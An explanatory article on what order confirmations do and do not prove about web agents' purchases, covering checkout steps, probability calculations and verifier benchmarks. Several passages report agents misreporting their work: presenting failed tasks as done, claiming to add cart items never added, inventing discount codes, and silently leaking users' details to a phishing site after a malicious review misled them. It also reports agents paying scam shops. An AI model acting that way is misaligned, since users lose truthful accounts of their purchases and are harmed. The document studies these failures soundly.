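# What Transaction Confirmations from Web Agents Do and Do Not Establish

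## How an agent's purchase ends in a confirmation

A web agent is an AI system that operates a web browser for a person. It opens pages, clicks, types into forms and reads the results until the task looks finished. A purchase usually ends with a confirmation from the seller, which may be a success page, an order number, a receipt or an email. The agent passes this on to its user as proof that the task is done.

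A confirmation is good evidence that the seller recorded an order, but much weaker evidence that the order has the right date, name, size, quantity or fare. People who shop for themselves sometimes book the wrong day too, but they know which day they meant and look at the pages as they order. When an agent places the order, the person who knows what it should be may see very little until the confirmation arrives.

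### What agents can buy

In June 2026 this was still mostly a future problem. *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (Kahn, 2026) reported on an industry panel where Matt Maher, who runs the research firm M7 Innovations, said customers could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase. He blamed security protocols, a lack of standards and retailers that blocked outside agents.

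Three months later Meta launched Muse in the United States. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* describes an agent that runs on its own virtual machine, opens its own browser and pays with a card generated for each transaction. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) mentions booking travel, filling out forms and making purchases. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) lists trips, concert tickets and restaurants among the things the agent can book. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* reported that an agent in a British trial in November paid for pizzas straight from a bank account.

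On 12 November, the travel platform Travelport, the start-up Booked AI, the payments firm Basis Theory and Mastercard announced a demonstration in which an agent searched for a flight, booked it, paid and obtained the ticket in one live transaction. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), the agent fetched live offers from a major airline, the user checked the flight and fare in a chat, and the payment went through before Travelport and the airline's own systems processed the booking and issued the ticket. The four companies have not said when the public can use it.

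Some large sellers refuse purchases by agents. Albu (2026) noted in *Meta partners with Shopify to power Muse AI checkout* that Amazon blocks Muse from its shop, while Shopify has opened its merchants' checkouts to Muse. According to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, United announced on 11 November that it was banning agents from booking flights for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules.

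Most of these products require the user's approval before the agent places an order. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains that each purchase needs a separate approval, even when the shopper has already connected the store and saved a card. Some companies also call this approval a "confirmation", which makes it easy to confuse with the confirmation the seller issues after the order is placed. An approval can also cover less than the whole order. Stripe, whose Link wallet pays for Muse's purchases, describes consumers approving "the transaction total" in the chat.

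### One booking, step by step

Take a request for two seats on Saturday 13 March 2027, for Ana and Tom Silva, on a fare that allows changes, with the tickets sent to Ana. The agent books Sunday 14 March instead and receives a valid order number. Nothing in the checkout has malfunctioned. On an ordinary travel site the booking would run roughly like this:

1. The agent opens the product page. In a shop that page describes one item; on a travel site it is a list of flights for a route and a day.
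2. It picks the options. Shops sell many products in several variants, versions that share a name but differ in size, colour, capacity, pack or model year. AI Engineer's *Agentic Commerce*, a guide for developers, cites a Google example in which three shirt sizes in three colours make nine variants. For the Silvas the options are the date and the price tier, the class of fare that sets both the price and the conditions. Here the error could come in. On a calendar whose weeks start on Monday, the last column holds the Sundays, and an agent that takes it for the Saturday column clicks on 14 March.
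3. The site puts the selection in a cart, a provisional list of items and quantities. Some sellers also reserve the stock or freeze the price for a limited time.
4. The agent fills in the form with the passengers' names, an email address for the tickets and the payment details.
5. The site shows a review page with the order and its total price. An agent that needs approval normally stops at about this point and asks for it.
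6. The agent presses the last button. The browser then sends the seller a commit request, the message that places the order. For the Silvas it would contain the flight on 14 March, a fare code, two names, Ana's email address and a token that stands for the card.
7. The seller's software runs its checks on that message.
8. If the checks pass, the software writes an order record. This is the entry in the seller's system for what the buyer ordered, for whom, when and at what price. Each such detail is a field.
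9. The site returns a success page to the browser, usually with an order number on it.
10. The seller sends an email to the address from the form.

After the agent clicks 14 March on the calendar, every later page that shows a date shows 14 March. The success page and the email report the order accurately, but they repeat the agent's mistake because the seller builds them from a record of the agent's choices.

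Some sellers let agents exchange structured messages with the checkout instead of using its screens, but the sequence barely changes. For one such standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, AI Engineer lists states for missing information, readiness, processing, completion and cancellation. The seller's system locks the session during processing. "Completion" means that the payment succeeded and an order now exists, not that the order is for the day the buyer had in mind.

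### What the seller's software checks

For most goods, the software checks stock first. If a reservation expired while the agent was filling in the form, the software has to claim the item again, and AI Engineer warns that the order can fail if someone else has taken it. A price freeze does not prevent this, because it holds the price without reserving the item. For a flight, the equivalent check is whether two seats remain at the chosen fare.

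The seller also needs the bank or card network to authorise the payment. The order details must be in the right format too. An email address needs an @ sign, a postcode has to fit the country, a passenger's name should not contain digits, and a travel date cannot be in the past. Individual sellers add their own rules. Amazon's *Conditions of Use & Sale* (2025), which govern its British shop, limit orders to the quantities a normal household would need.

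Each of these tests compares the commit request with something the seller or the bank already holds: an inventory, a price list, an account, or a set of rules. None of these contains the user's request. The Silvas gave their instructions to the agent in a chat that the travel site never receives, so the site cannot check the date against them. Better checkout software would not fix this unless someone sent the user's request, or a record of what the user approved, along with the order.

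The checks catch orders that the seller cannot fulfil or will not accept. A booking for 30 February fails, as does one for a full flight. A booking for 14 March instead of 13 March passes because it is still a valid order. The same goes for a medium shirt instead of a large one, or a correctly formatted address where the recipient no longer lives. A confirmation therefore rules out invalid orders fairly well, but it does not rule out mistakes that turn one valid order into another.

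Sellers' terms reflect this division of labour. Amazon makes the customer responsible for "ensuring that the details you provide us with are correct and complete". Its terms do not distinguish between details the customer typed and details software typed for her.

### What each kind of confirmation comes from

An agent may cite any of several things as its proof, and they do not all come from the same place.

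The success page is the website's response to the commit request. Its content depends on the seller's template and can range from the full order to a line of thanks and a number. The agent sees this page without taking any further steps, so it is probably the easiest proof for an agent to get.

The order number identifies the order record but normally contains none of its fields. The Silvas' order number would look no more valid if the record had the right date, so the number is useful mainly for looking up the order.

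A payment receipt may come from the seller or from the company that handled the payment. The simplest receipts show only the amount, the payee, the payment date and part of the card number. If the Saturday and Sunday flights cost the same, their receipts could be identical.

The confirmation email generally contains more than the other forms of confirmation, and its legal role is more visible. At Amazon's British shop, the email lists the details of the order, but Amazon states that it only acknowledges receipt. The order is the customer's offer to buy, which Amazon accepts when it dispatches the product and sends a second email about the dispatch. An order sent in several packages can produce several contracts. Amazon's terms also provide for a price check before it takes payment, and for an email to the customer if a product turns out to be unavailable. Confirmations that look alike on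 the screen can therefore mark different stages of a sale. At Amazon, a customer can have one before the seller has finished its checks or charged the card, whereas "completion" under the Agentic Commerce Protocol comes after a successful payment.

Amazon's British site once offered an HP pocket computer for £7.32. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons ordered one and received an automated email that confirmed the purchase details but didn't make clear whether Amazon had accepted the order or only received it. The email even explained how to cancel "this contract". Amazon later cancelled the orders placed at the wrong price and, according to Pinsent Masons, soon listed the same product at £274.99. The firm advised online sellers to word the automatic reply as a bare acknowledgement, and Amazon's current terms treat it as one. Whether a seller later cancels an order or fails to deliver it is a separate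 question from whether the agent placed the right order.

Airlines, unlike shops, distinguish between a booking and a ticket. Qatar Airways' *Booking reference* describes the reference, or PNR (passenger name record), as a six-character code of letters and numbers. An e-ticket number has 13 digits, and a booking for several people has several e-ticket numbers. The Silvas would have one booking reference and two ticket numbers.

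The two identifiers are also created at different times. A customer of the online travel agency Trip.com has a booking reference as soon as they book. Trip.com's *Flight Ticketing Status* describes the reference as a number that identifies the passenger and the flight in the airline's system, and says that a customer who has one has a recorded booking and only needs to wait for the airline to issue the ticket. *E-ticket and PNR Number*, from the travel agency OneTwoTrip, defines the ticket as a digital entry in the airline's database and says that the customer will receive a receipt by email after payment. The ticket contains the itinerary, times, airports, airline, travel class, and passenger and payment information.

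A passenger needs a ticket to fly, not just a reservation. The ticket usually follows once the airline has confirmed; One Mile at Time's *Airline Ticket Numbers* says travellers will be fine "99.99% of the time", though this is a blogger's figure of speech, not a measurement. The same post describes reservations that had a confirmation code but no ticket number. This can happen with award tickets on partner airlines, when communication between the two carriers breaks down, and the traveller may learn only days later that no ticket was issued. An agent that stops at the booking reference may therefore stop too early, and checking for a ticket number would catch this problem. It would not catch the problem with the Silvas' Sunday flight, because they have valid tickets, issued for 14 March.

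### From the order to what the person wanted

For a purchase to be right, four things have to hold, each resting on the one before:

1. An order exists.
2. Its fields have certain values.
3. Those values match the request.
4. The request says what the person wanted.

The status of a confirmation, meaning the fact that the seller issued one, is evidence only for link 1. If an agent reports a purchase and link 1 is broken, the report is a false completion because nobody placed an order. A genuine order number rules that out. The contents of a confirmation can also support link 2, but only for the details the seller included. If the Silvas' email contains "Sunday 14 March 2027", that is strong evidence that the order record has that date.

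To check link 3, someone has to compare the email with the request and notice that one has the 14th and the other the 13th. The Silvas' booking breaks at this link, which makes it a wrong-field order, meaning that the seller accepted and confirmed it but at least one field differs from the request. A reader can check the other fields only if the seller prints them. Ana's name is likely to appear, but the right to change the flight may be in fare conditions on another page.

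An agent's closing message can blur these links. Suppose it tells the Silvas that they are booked for Saturday 13 March and gives the order number. The number comes from the seller, but the date may come from the agent's own notes of what it set out to do, and appearing next to a genuine number makes it seem more credible than it should. AI Engineer treats the seller's system as the authority on the facts of an order and the assistant's summary as a representation of them. Mills (2026) quotes Nambi Palanivelu of the IT firm Cognizant making a similar point about hotel bookings and payments, that AI can recommend but "the system of record has to commit". The quotation appears in *Seeking Value*, a Newsweek piece about a video series that Cognizant presented.

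The seller can't establish link 4, and the agent can establish it only in part. Mills gives the example of a request to book a trip within company policy, which leaves open whose policy applies and what it restricts. The Silvas' request is ambiguous in a similar but smaller way. "A fare that allows changes" could mean free changes or changes for a fee, and an agent that buys the cheaper of the two has matched the wording. If Ana had typed 13 March when the family party was on the 20th, a correct booking for the 13th would match her request but put the couple on the wrong flight.

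## The view that a confirmation shows the task is done

The simplest rule for judging an agent's purchase is that the task is done once the seller confirms the order. The agent works until it sees the success page, then reports success and passes on the order number. By this rule the Silvas' agent succeeded even though it booked two seats for the wrong day, because the travel site gave it a valid order number.

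### Where tasks end at the order page

This view is more a practice than a position anyone argues for. For example, Skyvern's *Reliability tips*, a guide for people who write instructions for the company's browser agents, recommends the line "COMPLETE when you see 'Order confirmed'", because an agent without a clear end point may keep clicking or stop too early. In Stripe's *AI shopping assistants*, an agent's purchase ends with a notification that gives the user the order number.

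Standards for structured checkouts also define a purchase as finished once an order exists. In the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* (2026), the seller sets each checkout's status, and "completed" means "Order placed successfully". The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout lifecycle* likewise treats completion as a final state.

Skyvern doesn't treat its stopping rule as a test of whether the order is right. In the same guide, it warns that agents can "silently produce wrong results" and recommends checking a form before the agent submits it. In Skyvern's account of its first autonomous order, the agent had to check the variant, price, cart contents and total, and enter the right recipient's address, before it paid. Extracting the confirmation number was the last of 14 steps. A developer who copies only that step leaves out the checks that made the stopping rule reasonable.

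### The case for relying on it

The best argument for relying on a confirmation is that it comes from the seller, who has to deliver the goods. An agent that reports a successful purchase is assessing its own work. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the evidence that could matter in a dispute over an agent's purchase. It puts the agent's own record in the lowest class because that record supports only the claim that the agent reports having seen something. A confirmation signed by the seller ranks higher because the seller cannot later deny having committed to its terms.

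Some sellers' systems already sign the messages they send when an order is created or changed, as the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API* requires. The signature is an HMAC, a code that the seller computes from the message and a secret key it shares with the recipient. The recipient repeats the computation, and if anyone has altered the message, the codes will not match. Each message must also contain the full order, not just the latest change, so it is far more useful than a success page that only thanks the buyer.

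A web agent that clicks through an ordinary shop gets no such signature. It sees a page, and the user may see only the agent's report of that page, which puts the evidence back in the lowest class. *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?* reports that a shopping agent Kankaala built for the security company F-Secure invented a discount code in some of its 100 runs in a simulated marketplace. An agent could invent an order number in the same way, but the user can check the number with the seller. The seller's email is better still, if it goes straight to the user's inbox. UCP requires the seller to send one after every completed checkout, and to return an order ID and a link to the full order.

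The second argument is that collecting a confirmation requires no extra step, second model or help from the user. Other checks take time, and waiting for a person can make a purchase fail. Skyvern warns that a browser session may expire while the agent waits for someone to approve an action. One remedy it suggests is to skip human approval when time is short and review the results afterwards.

Waiting for a confirmation also catches failed payments and the unfinished tasks that web agents are prone to leave. Skyvern describes agents that fill in every field, consider the form done and stop before they click Submit. Studies cited by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, including ClawBench, report that agents complete far fewer tasks on live websites than earlier results suggested. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a session whose payment fails can go back from processing to being ready for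 payment, so an agent that reported success during processing would have done so too early.

The rule works best for tasks where little can go wrong. If someone asks an agent to reorder a printer cartridge and send it to the address the shop has on file, almost any failure would happen at checkout, and a mistake may be easy to reverse. A trip like the Silvas' leaves far more room for error.

*RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a proposal for settling disputes over agents' work, also separates what an agent did from whether its action satisfied the request. One of its examples is an agent that books non-refundable flights for the wrong week.

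### How much a confirmation adds

The value of a confirmation depends on how the agent tends to fail. Suppose an agent attempts 100 purchases. It places the right order in 70, no order in 20, and an order with a wrong field in 10. Assume for now that sellers confirm every order they record and that no confirmation appears without an order.

Before any confirmation arrives, the chance that an attempt produced the right order is 70%. A confirmation rules out the 20 attempts in 100 that produced no order. Of the remaining 80, 70 are right, so the chance rises to 87.5%, a large gain from evidence that takes no extra work to obtain.

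The whole gain comes from ruling out the missing orders. We can see why using the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio above 1 favours the first explanation, a ratio below 1 favours the second, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

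In this example, right orders and wrong-field orders both always produce a confirmation, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The odds of a right order against a wrong-field order therefore remain 70 to 10 after the confirmation arrives. The confirmation does rule out the possibility that no order was placed, because an attempt with no order never produces one.

This applies only to the status of a confirmation. Its contents can still differ between a right order and a wrong one.

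Now suppose the developers improve the agent so that it gets stuck far less often. Out of 100 attempts, 88 end in a correct order, 10 still end in an order with a wrong field, and 2 end with no order. A confirmation now raises the chance that the order is correct from 88% to 88/98, or about 89.8%. That is an increase of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 17.5 for the first agent.

In general, if *r* is the share of attempts that give the right order and *n* the share that give no order, a confirmation raises the chance of a right order from *r* to *r*/(1 − *n*). The gain is *r* × *n*/(1 − *n*), which shrinks towards zero as *n* does. The table adds a third invented agent that also makes fewer field errors.

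| Agent (invented numbers) | Right order | No order | Wrong-field order | Chance of a right order before confirmation | Chance after confirmation | Failures ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often gets stuck | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70% | 87.5% | 20 of 30 |
| Rarely gets stuck | 88 | 2 | 10 | 88% | 89.8% | 2 of 12 |
| Rarely gets stuck, few field errors | 97 | 2 | 1 | 97% | 99.0% | 2 of 3 |

As agents get better at finishing checkouts, a confirmation rules out a smaller share of their failures unless wrong fields become rarer too. It rules out two-thirds of the first agent's failures but only a sixth of the second's. To get back to two-thirds, wrong-field orders have to fall tenfold, as missing orders did. A confirmed order from the third agent deserves much more trust, but nearly all of that trust comes from the agent's accuracy rather than the confirmation.

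The second agent may be too favorable an example, because it assumes that all 18 of the extra completed orders are right. If one in eight of them has a wrong field, the same rate as among the first agent's orders, then 100 attempts give on average 85.75 right orders and 12.25 wrong-field orders. The chance that a confirmed order is right is then 87.5%, the same as before the improvement. Because the agent completes more purchases at the same error rate, the user gets more wrong orders.

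Kankaala saw similar outcomes in her 100 runs. The agent sometimes completed the purchase without trouble, sometimes stopped midway, and sometimes put too many items in the cart. She was testing whether a malicious product review could mislead the agent and did not report how often each outcome occurred, so her results cannot replace the invented numbers. In 12 runs, the agent gave the user's personal details to a phishing site while looking for a discount, a harm that is not an error in any field. The agent almost never mentioned this when it had finished, and a genuine confirmation for the right coat would not have revealed it.

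### Success pages without an order

The calculation assumed that a confirmation appears only when there is an order. That assumption can fail if the agent misreads a page or the shop is fake.

The page most easily mistaken for a success page is the review page just before it. The two often show the same product information and delivery details and differ only in whether there is a "place order" button, as Amazon Pay's *Optimize your mobile checkout experience in five simple ways* points out. Baymard, a company that tests the usability of online shops, has watched some mobile shoppers take the review page for the confirmation and leave, believing they have ordered. Its *250 Mobile 'Review Order' Examples* reports that, in the most severe instances, this mistake accounts for up to 10% of mobile checkout abandonments. Baymard's *700 'Review Order' Design Examples*, which draws on a benchmark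 of 325 shopping sites, describes the same mistake without restricting it to mobile checkouts.

Baymard tested people, so its figure doesn't directly measure how often agents make this mistake. An agent that reads the page's underlying text may find the button more reliably than a shopper with a small screen. But Skyvern's agents work from screenshots, and a screenshot of the visible part of the page will not include a button further down. An agent with a loosely worded stopping rule could also confuse "Confirm order", an instruction to the buyer, with "Order confirmed", a report from the seller.

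Requiring an order number is a better rule than requiring a page that looks like a confirmation, but the number has to be the order's own. Under UCP, a checkout session gets an identifier at the start, before any order exists. The order's identifier arrives only in the response to the final call. If an agent reports the session's identifier instead, the identifier is real but proves only that a checkout began.

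An order number does not show that a shop is real, because whoever runs a fake shop can also run its success page. An agent may pay such a shop. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes a test in which the security company asked Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity, to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs Comet refused, in some it asked the user to complete the checkout, and in some it completed the purchase using the saved address and card. Guardio did not say how often each happened.

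A larger and more recent test, *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this was not limited to one browser. It tested agents built on six models on reconstructions of 363 scam websites, with simulated payments. Depending on the model, the agents went ahead with the payment or other final action in 11% to 35% of attempts. For scams in which the seller cannot or will not supply what it offers, the range was 16% to 49%. The same agents completed 94% to 100% of tasks on legitimate websites, so being able to finish a checkout did not protect them from scams.

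When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the fraudulent sites, including most of those that had deceived them. In a separate comparison on three of the models, a one-sentence warning in the user's request cut deception by 24 percentage points. The agents could often spot the fraud but did not act on it while they had a purchase to complete. A rule to work until a confirmation appears gives an agent no reason to check who is issuing it.

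People run into the same problem. Tom's Guide's *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT* describes a journalist's order for a swimsuit and a pair of shorts from what she took to be a brand's official website, which ChatGPT had recommended. When nothing arrived, she contacted the real company and learned that it had never received her order. She needed the company's own records to find this out, and she could reach them only by contacting the company outside the website.

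Signed confirmations do not solve this, because a fake shop can sign its own messages. A signature shows that the message came from whoever holds the key. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues write that a merchant's signature provides "non-repudiation, not truth". The payment processor's record is more useful, since it comes from outside the shop and identifies the merchant that took the money. If that is not the company the user meant to buy from, something may be wrong, although honest shops sometimes trade under one name and take payments under another.

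These cases lower the first agent's figures somewhat. Suppose that 4 of its 20 attempts without a genuine order end on a misread review page or a fake shop's success page. The agent then reports 84 confirmations, 70 of them for right orders, so the chance of a right order given a confirmation falls from 87.5% to 83.3%. The likelihood ratio between a right order and no order becomes 5, because a confirmation appears in every attempt that produces a right order and in a fifth of those that produce no order. Of the 14 misleading confirmations, 10 are still genuine confirmations from real sellers for orders with a wrong field.

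## The view that the order must be compared with the request

People who build tests for agents rarely count a confirmation as success. In their tests, an agent passes only if the contents of the order match what the user wanted. A program compares each field of the order with an expected value that the designers wrote beforehand. For the Silvas' booking, they would have written 13 March. The program would have found 14 March in the order record, and the run would have failed despite its valid order number.

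Such a program is called a verifier, meaning a program or model that judges whether an agent did its task. Since 2022, verifiers for shopping and booking have become stricter and have shifted from checking the product page to checking the seller's records.

### Partial credit for a purchase

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated shop from 1.18 million products listed on Amazon. Crowd workers each looked at a target product and wrote a request for it, 12,087 requests in all. The agent searches, opens product pages, picks options and clicks "Buy", which ends the run. A program then scores the purchase:

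reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + price point) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

Attributes are properties such as "waterproof", which the program looks up in a hidden list for each product. Options are the choices on the page, such as colour or size, that select a variant. The price point is 1 if the price is within the user's limit and 0 if not. The type match lowers the whole score if the agent bought a different kind of product. Without it, butter could score well against a request for plant-based meat, since both may be cruelty-free, non-GMO and sold in packs of two.

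One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have soft soles and cost less than $90. That makes two attributes, one option and a price limit. Suppose the agent buys the right sneakers in red. The type match is 1, both attributes and the price fit, and the colour does not:

1 × (2 + 0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.75

A score of 3/4 is generous for shoes that the buyer may well return. The formula also penalizes the same mistake less when the request is longer. With six attributes instead of two, the red sneakers would score 7/8.

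Yao and colleagues therefore also reported a success rate, which counts only purchases with a reward of 1. The average score can rise while the success rate falls. The researchers first trained an agent to imitate human shoppers, then trained it further to earn the reward. The extra training raised its average score from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, but its success rate went from 29.1% to 28.7%, and its score for options fell from 45.2 to 38.9. The agent got better at finding roughly the right product but worse at choosing the variant. Human experts scored 73.9 on options, the part of the task where the agents trailed them most.

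The simplest method in the study was a fixed rule that pasted the request into the search box and bought the first result without choosing any options. It bought something every time, but only 9.6% of its purchases were right. A test that counted completed purchases would have scored it at 100%.

### Comparing the seller's records

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) moved the comparison into the seller's database. Its agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer simulated by a language model and uses software tools to read or change the company's records. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the final database is identical to the one that the correct actions would have produced.

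In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money. The only correct change to the database is to return the bottle and refund a particular credit card. The agent also has to tell her two sums, $54.04 and $41.64. It may look things up in any order and word its replies as it likes. But if it refunds a different card or returns an extra item, the final database differs from the correct one and the agent scores 0.

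This method works only if each request has exactly one right outcome. If the instructions left the payment method open, the simulated customer might name a different card in each run, and several correct runs would leave different databases. Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions until they could find no more ambiguity, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to find the faulty ones. They still called a full score "necessary but not sufficient", because an agent could make the right change without the customer's approval, and the database would not show that the approval was missing.

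They also examined 36 failed runs by GPT-4o in the shop. In 55% of them, the agent had filled in a wrong detail or given the customer wrong or incomplete information. One simulated customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with a mains adapter. The agent picked the wrong lamp and the customer approved it without checking its features, but comparing the databases caught the error.

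Garg, Caples and colleagues applied this kind of check to agents that use a browser in *REAL*, a 2025 conference paper. They built replicas of 11 well-known websites, including Amazon's shop and United's booking site. Each replica stores its data in the browser. A program records that data before and after the run and tests the changes against a list of required values, all of which must match exactly. For the Silvas, the list might contain the date, two names and a fare class. The best model at the time completed 41% of the 112 tasks, some of which only required the agent to find information.

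A list of required values is easier to write than a complete final database, but it can miss errors. If the agent books the right flight but also buys travel insurance that nobody wanted, comparing whole databases will reveal the extra purchase, while checking the list will reveal it only if the designer included a line about insurance.

Agents have improved greatly on these tests. *τ-bench* has had two successors. The first, described in *MUA-RL* (2025), added a telecoms setting in which the customer can also change things, and *Phantom Merge* (2026) uses the second. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) collected 9,876 scored runs of the first successor by eight newer models, and 82% of the runs passed the final check. Of the 1,730 that failed, the paper classed 36% as false successes, in which the agent presented a failed task as done. The share was 45% in the airline setting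 and 47% in the shop setting. These false successes can include both false completions and changes with a wrong field, and someone who read only the agents' closing messages would have missed both.

Newer tests also check for side effects. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes AppWorld, a set of tasks across nine apps, as testing for unintended changes as well as completion. *Agent-Diff* (2026) copies the database tables before and after each run, and *SaaS-Bench* (2026) checks that emails went to the right recipients. The replicas are also improving. *WebHarbor* (2026) describes mirrors of real websites whose databases are byte-for-byte identical after every reset, so two agents can start from the same conditions.

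### Wrong carts and wrong speakers

In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) give a simulated customer a hidden list of products and quantities, and the agent has to fill the cart from the conversation. The cart passes only if it holds exactly the listed products and quantities. Eight fairly small models, all free to download, passed 30% to 57% of shopping trials.

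The researchers report two further measures to tell missing items from unwanted ones. Recall is the share of the wanted units that are in the cart, and precision is the share of the units in the cart that the customer wanted. If a customer wants two shirts and one cap, and the cart holds two shirts, three caps and a belt, three units match because only one of the caps counts. Recall is then 3/3, or 1.0, and precision is 3/6, or 0.5.

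In one trial the customer asked for "some shirts n sneakers" and then chose particular ones. The final cart contained everything the customer wanted (a recall of 1.0), but nearly two-thirds of the units in it were surplus (a precision of 0.344). The hidden list had 15 products and the cart had 28, including nine units of an item when the customer wanted only one. A test for missing items would have passed this cart. A shop would probably have accepted the order too, unless it exceeded a limit on quantities.

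If each size has its own product code, a wrong variant lowers both measures, because a medium shirt bought instead of a large one counts as one missing item and one unwanted item.

Checking the cart also shows whether an agent has claimed to add items that aren't there. One agent told its customer that it had added a trucker cap and a beanie when it had not yet sent the shop any instruction to add them.

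*Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a shopping task in which the user wants a portable Bluetooth speaker as a gift, at around the price of one bought recently but not the same model. It should have a cylindrical body with a black mesh grille between solid, smooth ends. The listings do not mention this design, so the agent has to look at the photographs, and nobody could check its choice from the product's description. In a successful run, the agent chose an EarFun speaker for $42.99.

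The verifier checks whether the right speaker is among the rows added to the shop's cart table during the run. In another run, the agent added a speaker that seemed plausible from its listing text. The new row had the wrong product number, so the run scored 0. Someone reading that cart would have seen a portable Bluetooth speaker and probably had no reason to object.

The researchers also used a model to judge the runs while they were building the tasks, and told it never to accept the agent's own words as proof. If an agent writes a note about the product it selected, the judge has to look up the selection in the shop's database.

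In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use a similar check to select training examples for Microsoft's browser agents. They copy a replica website's database before and after a run, and a program lists every row that changed. A language model then judges whether these are the changes the task called for "and nothing else". The judge works from the task instead of a list of expected field values, which is closer to the position of someone checking a real purchase, who has only the request and the order. Awadallah and colleagues report that this check makes fewer labelling errors than the model judge they use on live websites, where they cannot access the database.

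### The check on the Silvas' booking

Suppose the fare that the agent bought allows changes for a fee and includes no checked bags. A field-by-field check would give this result:

| Field | Requested | Ordered | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel date | Saturday 13 March 2027 | Sunday 14 March 2027 | No |
| Passengers | Ana Silva, Tom Silva | Ana Silva, Tom Silva | Yes |
| Seats | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Fare | Allows changes | Allows changes for a fee | Unclear |
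| Email for tickets | Ana's address | Ana's address | Yes |
| Checked bags | Not stated | None | Nothing to compare |

If the fare counts as a match, four of the five requested fields are right. Weighting the fields equally gives a score of 0.8, while requiring every field to match gives 0. The stricter rule suits this booking better, because tickets for the wrong day are of little use even if everything else is right. It would be too strict for a booking whose only error was sending the tickets to Tom's email address.

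The date is easy to check because the Silvas gave both the day and the date. The fare and the bags, the last two rows of the table without a clear answer, are harder to check. Real requests contain many fields like them.

### When nobody supplies the answers

Outside a test, the expected values have to come from the request. Such values are hard to write even for test designers, who have time and can rewrite an unclear request. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reviewed its 580 test tasks by hand and found 101 that needed correction. *ReIn* (2026) reports unreliable answers in *τ-bench* and uses only a hand-picked part of it.

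Many fields in an order never come up in the request. For example, few people who ask for a flight mention the number of bags, insurance and payment method, all of which an airline's form may require. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which generates tests for customer-service agents, fills such fields with the company's defaults. If a task needs any other value, the simulated user has to volunteer it. Real customers may not do so. Ana may want a checked bag but not mention it because she assumes that every ticket includes one.

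Some requests contradict themselves. If Ana had asked for "Saturday 14 March 2027", no flight could have matched, because that date is a Sunday. A check on the date alone would pass a flight on Sunday the 14th, and a check on the weekday alone would pass one on Saturday the 13th. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) includes shop tasks whose requirements cannot all hold at once. In those tasks, the right response is to identify the problem and change nothing.

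*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) measured how well agents shop when the opening request leaves out some of the shopper's requirements. Each of its 662 tasks has one target product from Amazon's catalogue and about ten requirements. Roughly 60% of these are in the opening request, 20% are in a profile the agent can look up, and 20% come out only if the agent asks a suitable question. The requirements in the opening request may also need interpretation. One shopper asks for a wireless charger with an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", which means micro-USB. The profile adds that the charger should be black and work with smartphones. The shopper also wants USB connectivity and an average rating of at least 3.5 stars, but mentions these only when asked.

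The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.6, recommended a suitable product in 57.1% of tasks. GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements in the opening request, but only 69.8% of those in the profile and 70.9% of those it had to ask about. On average, the models were right 51.8% of the time when at most one requirement in the request was worded indirectly, but only 27.2% of the time when three or more were.

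Newer models would probably do better, but the ranking of difficulty matters more than the scores. Checking the order against the opening request would cover only about 60% of what these shoppers wanted, the part that agents already handle best.

### Orders that differ from the answer but would do

A check can also be too strict. If two flights on 13 March have seats on a fare that allows changes, either one satisfies the Silvas' request. A test designer who listed only the morning flight as correct would wrongly fail an agent that booked the afternoon flight.

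The tests handle such substitutes differently. *WebShop* gives full marks to any product that meets the request, while *τ-bench* accepts only one final database state. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde acknowledge that their fixed list cannot represent a shopper who is still undecided or would accept several products.

Du and colleagues count a recommendation as correct if it is the target product or another product that meets every requirement. Of 1,838 correct recommendations, 83 (4.5%) were for a different product and would have been marked wrong if only the target counted. A model judged those 83 acceptable. The researchers checked the 17 from GPT-5.4 against the catalogue and reviews, and all 17 met every requirement.

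For real purchases, checking conditions makes more sense than checking for an exact product. Both flights on the 13th meet the condition "departs on 13 March", and the one on the 14th fails it. But the check is only reliable if the conditions are complete. If the Silvas need to arrive by noon and haven't told the agent, the afternoon flight still passes.

### When the same model orders and checks

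If nobody else writes down the expected values, the agent's own model could list them from the request and compare them with the order. This works well for slips, such as when the Silvas' agent understood the date correctly but clicked the wrong column of a calendar. If the same model rereads the request, it will very likely get 13 March again and notice that the order has the 14th.

Comparing the order with the request may not catch a misreading. Suppose Ana, who lives in London, types "3/4" to mean 3 April, but the model reads it as 4 March and books that date. When it derives the expected date from the same message, it may well get 4 March again, so the order appears to match.

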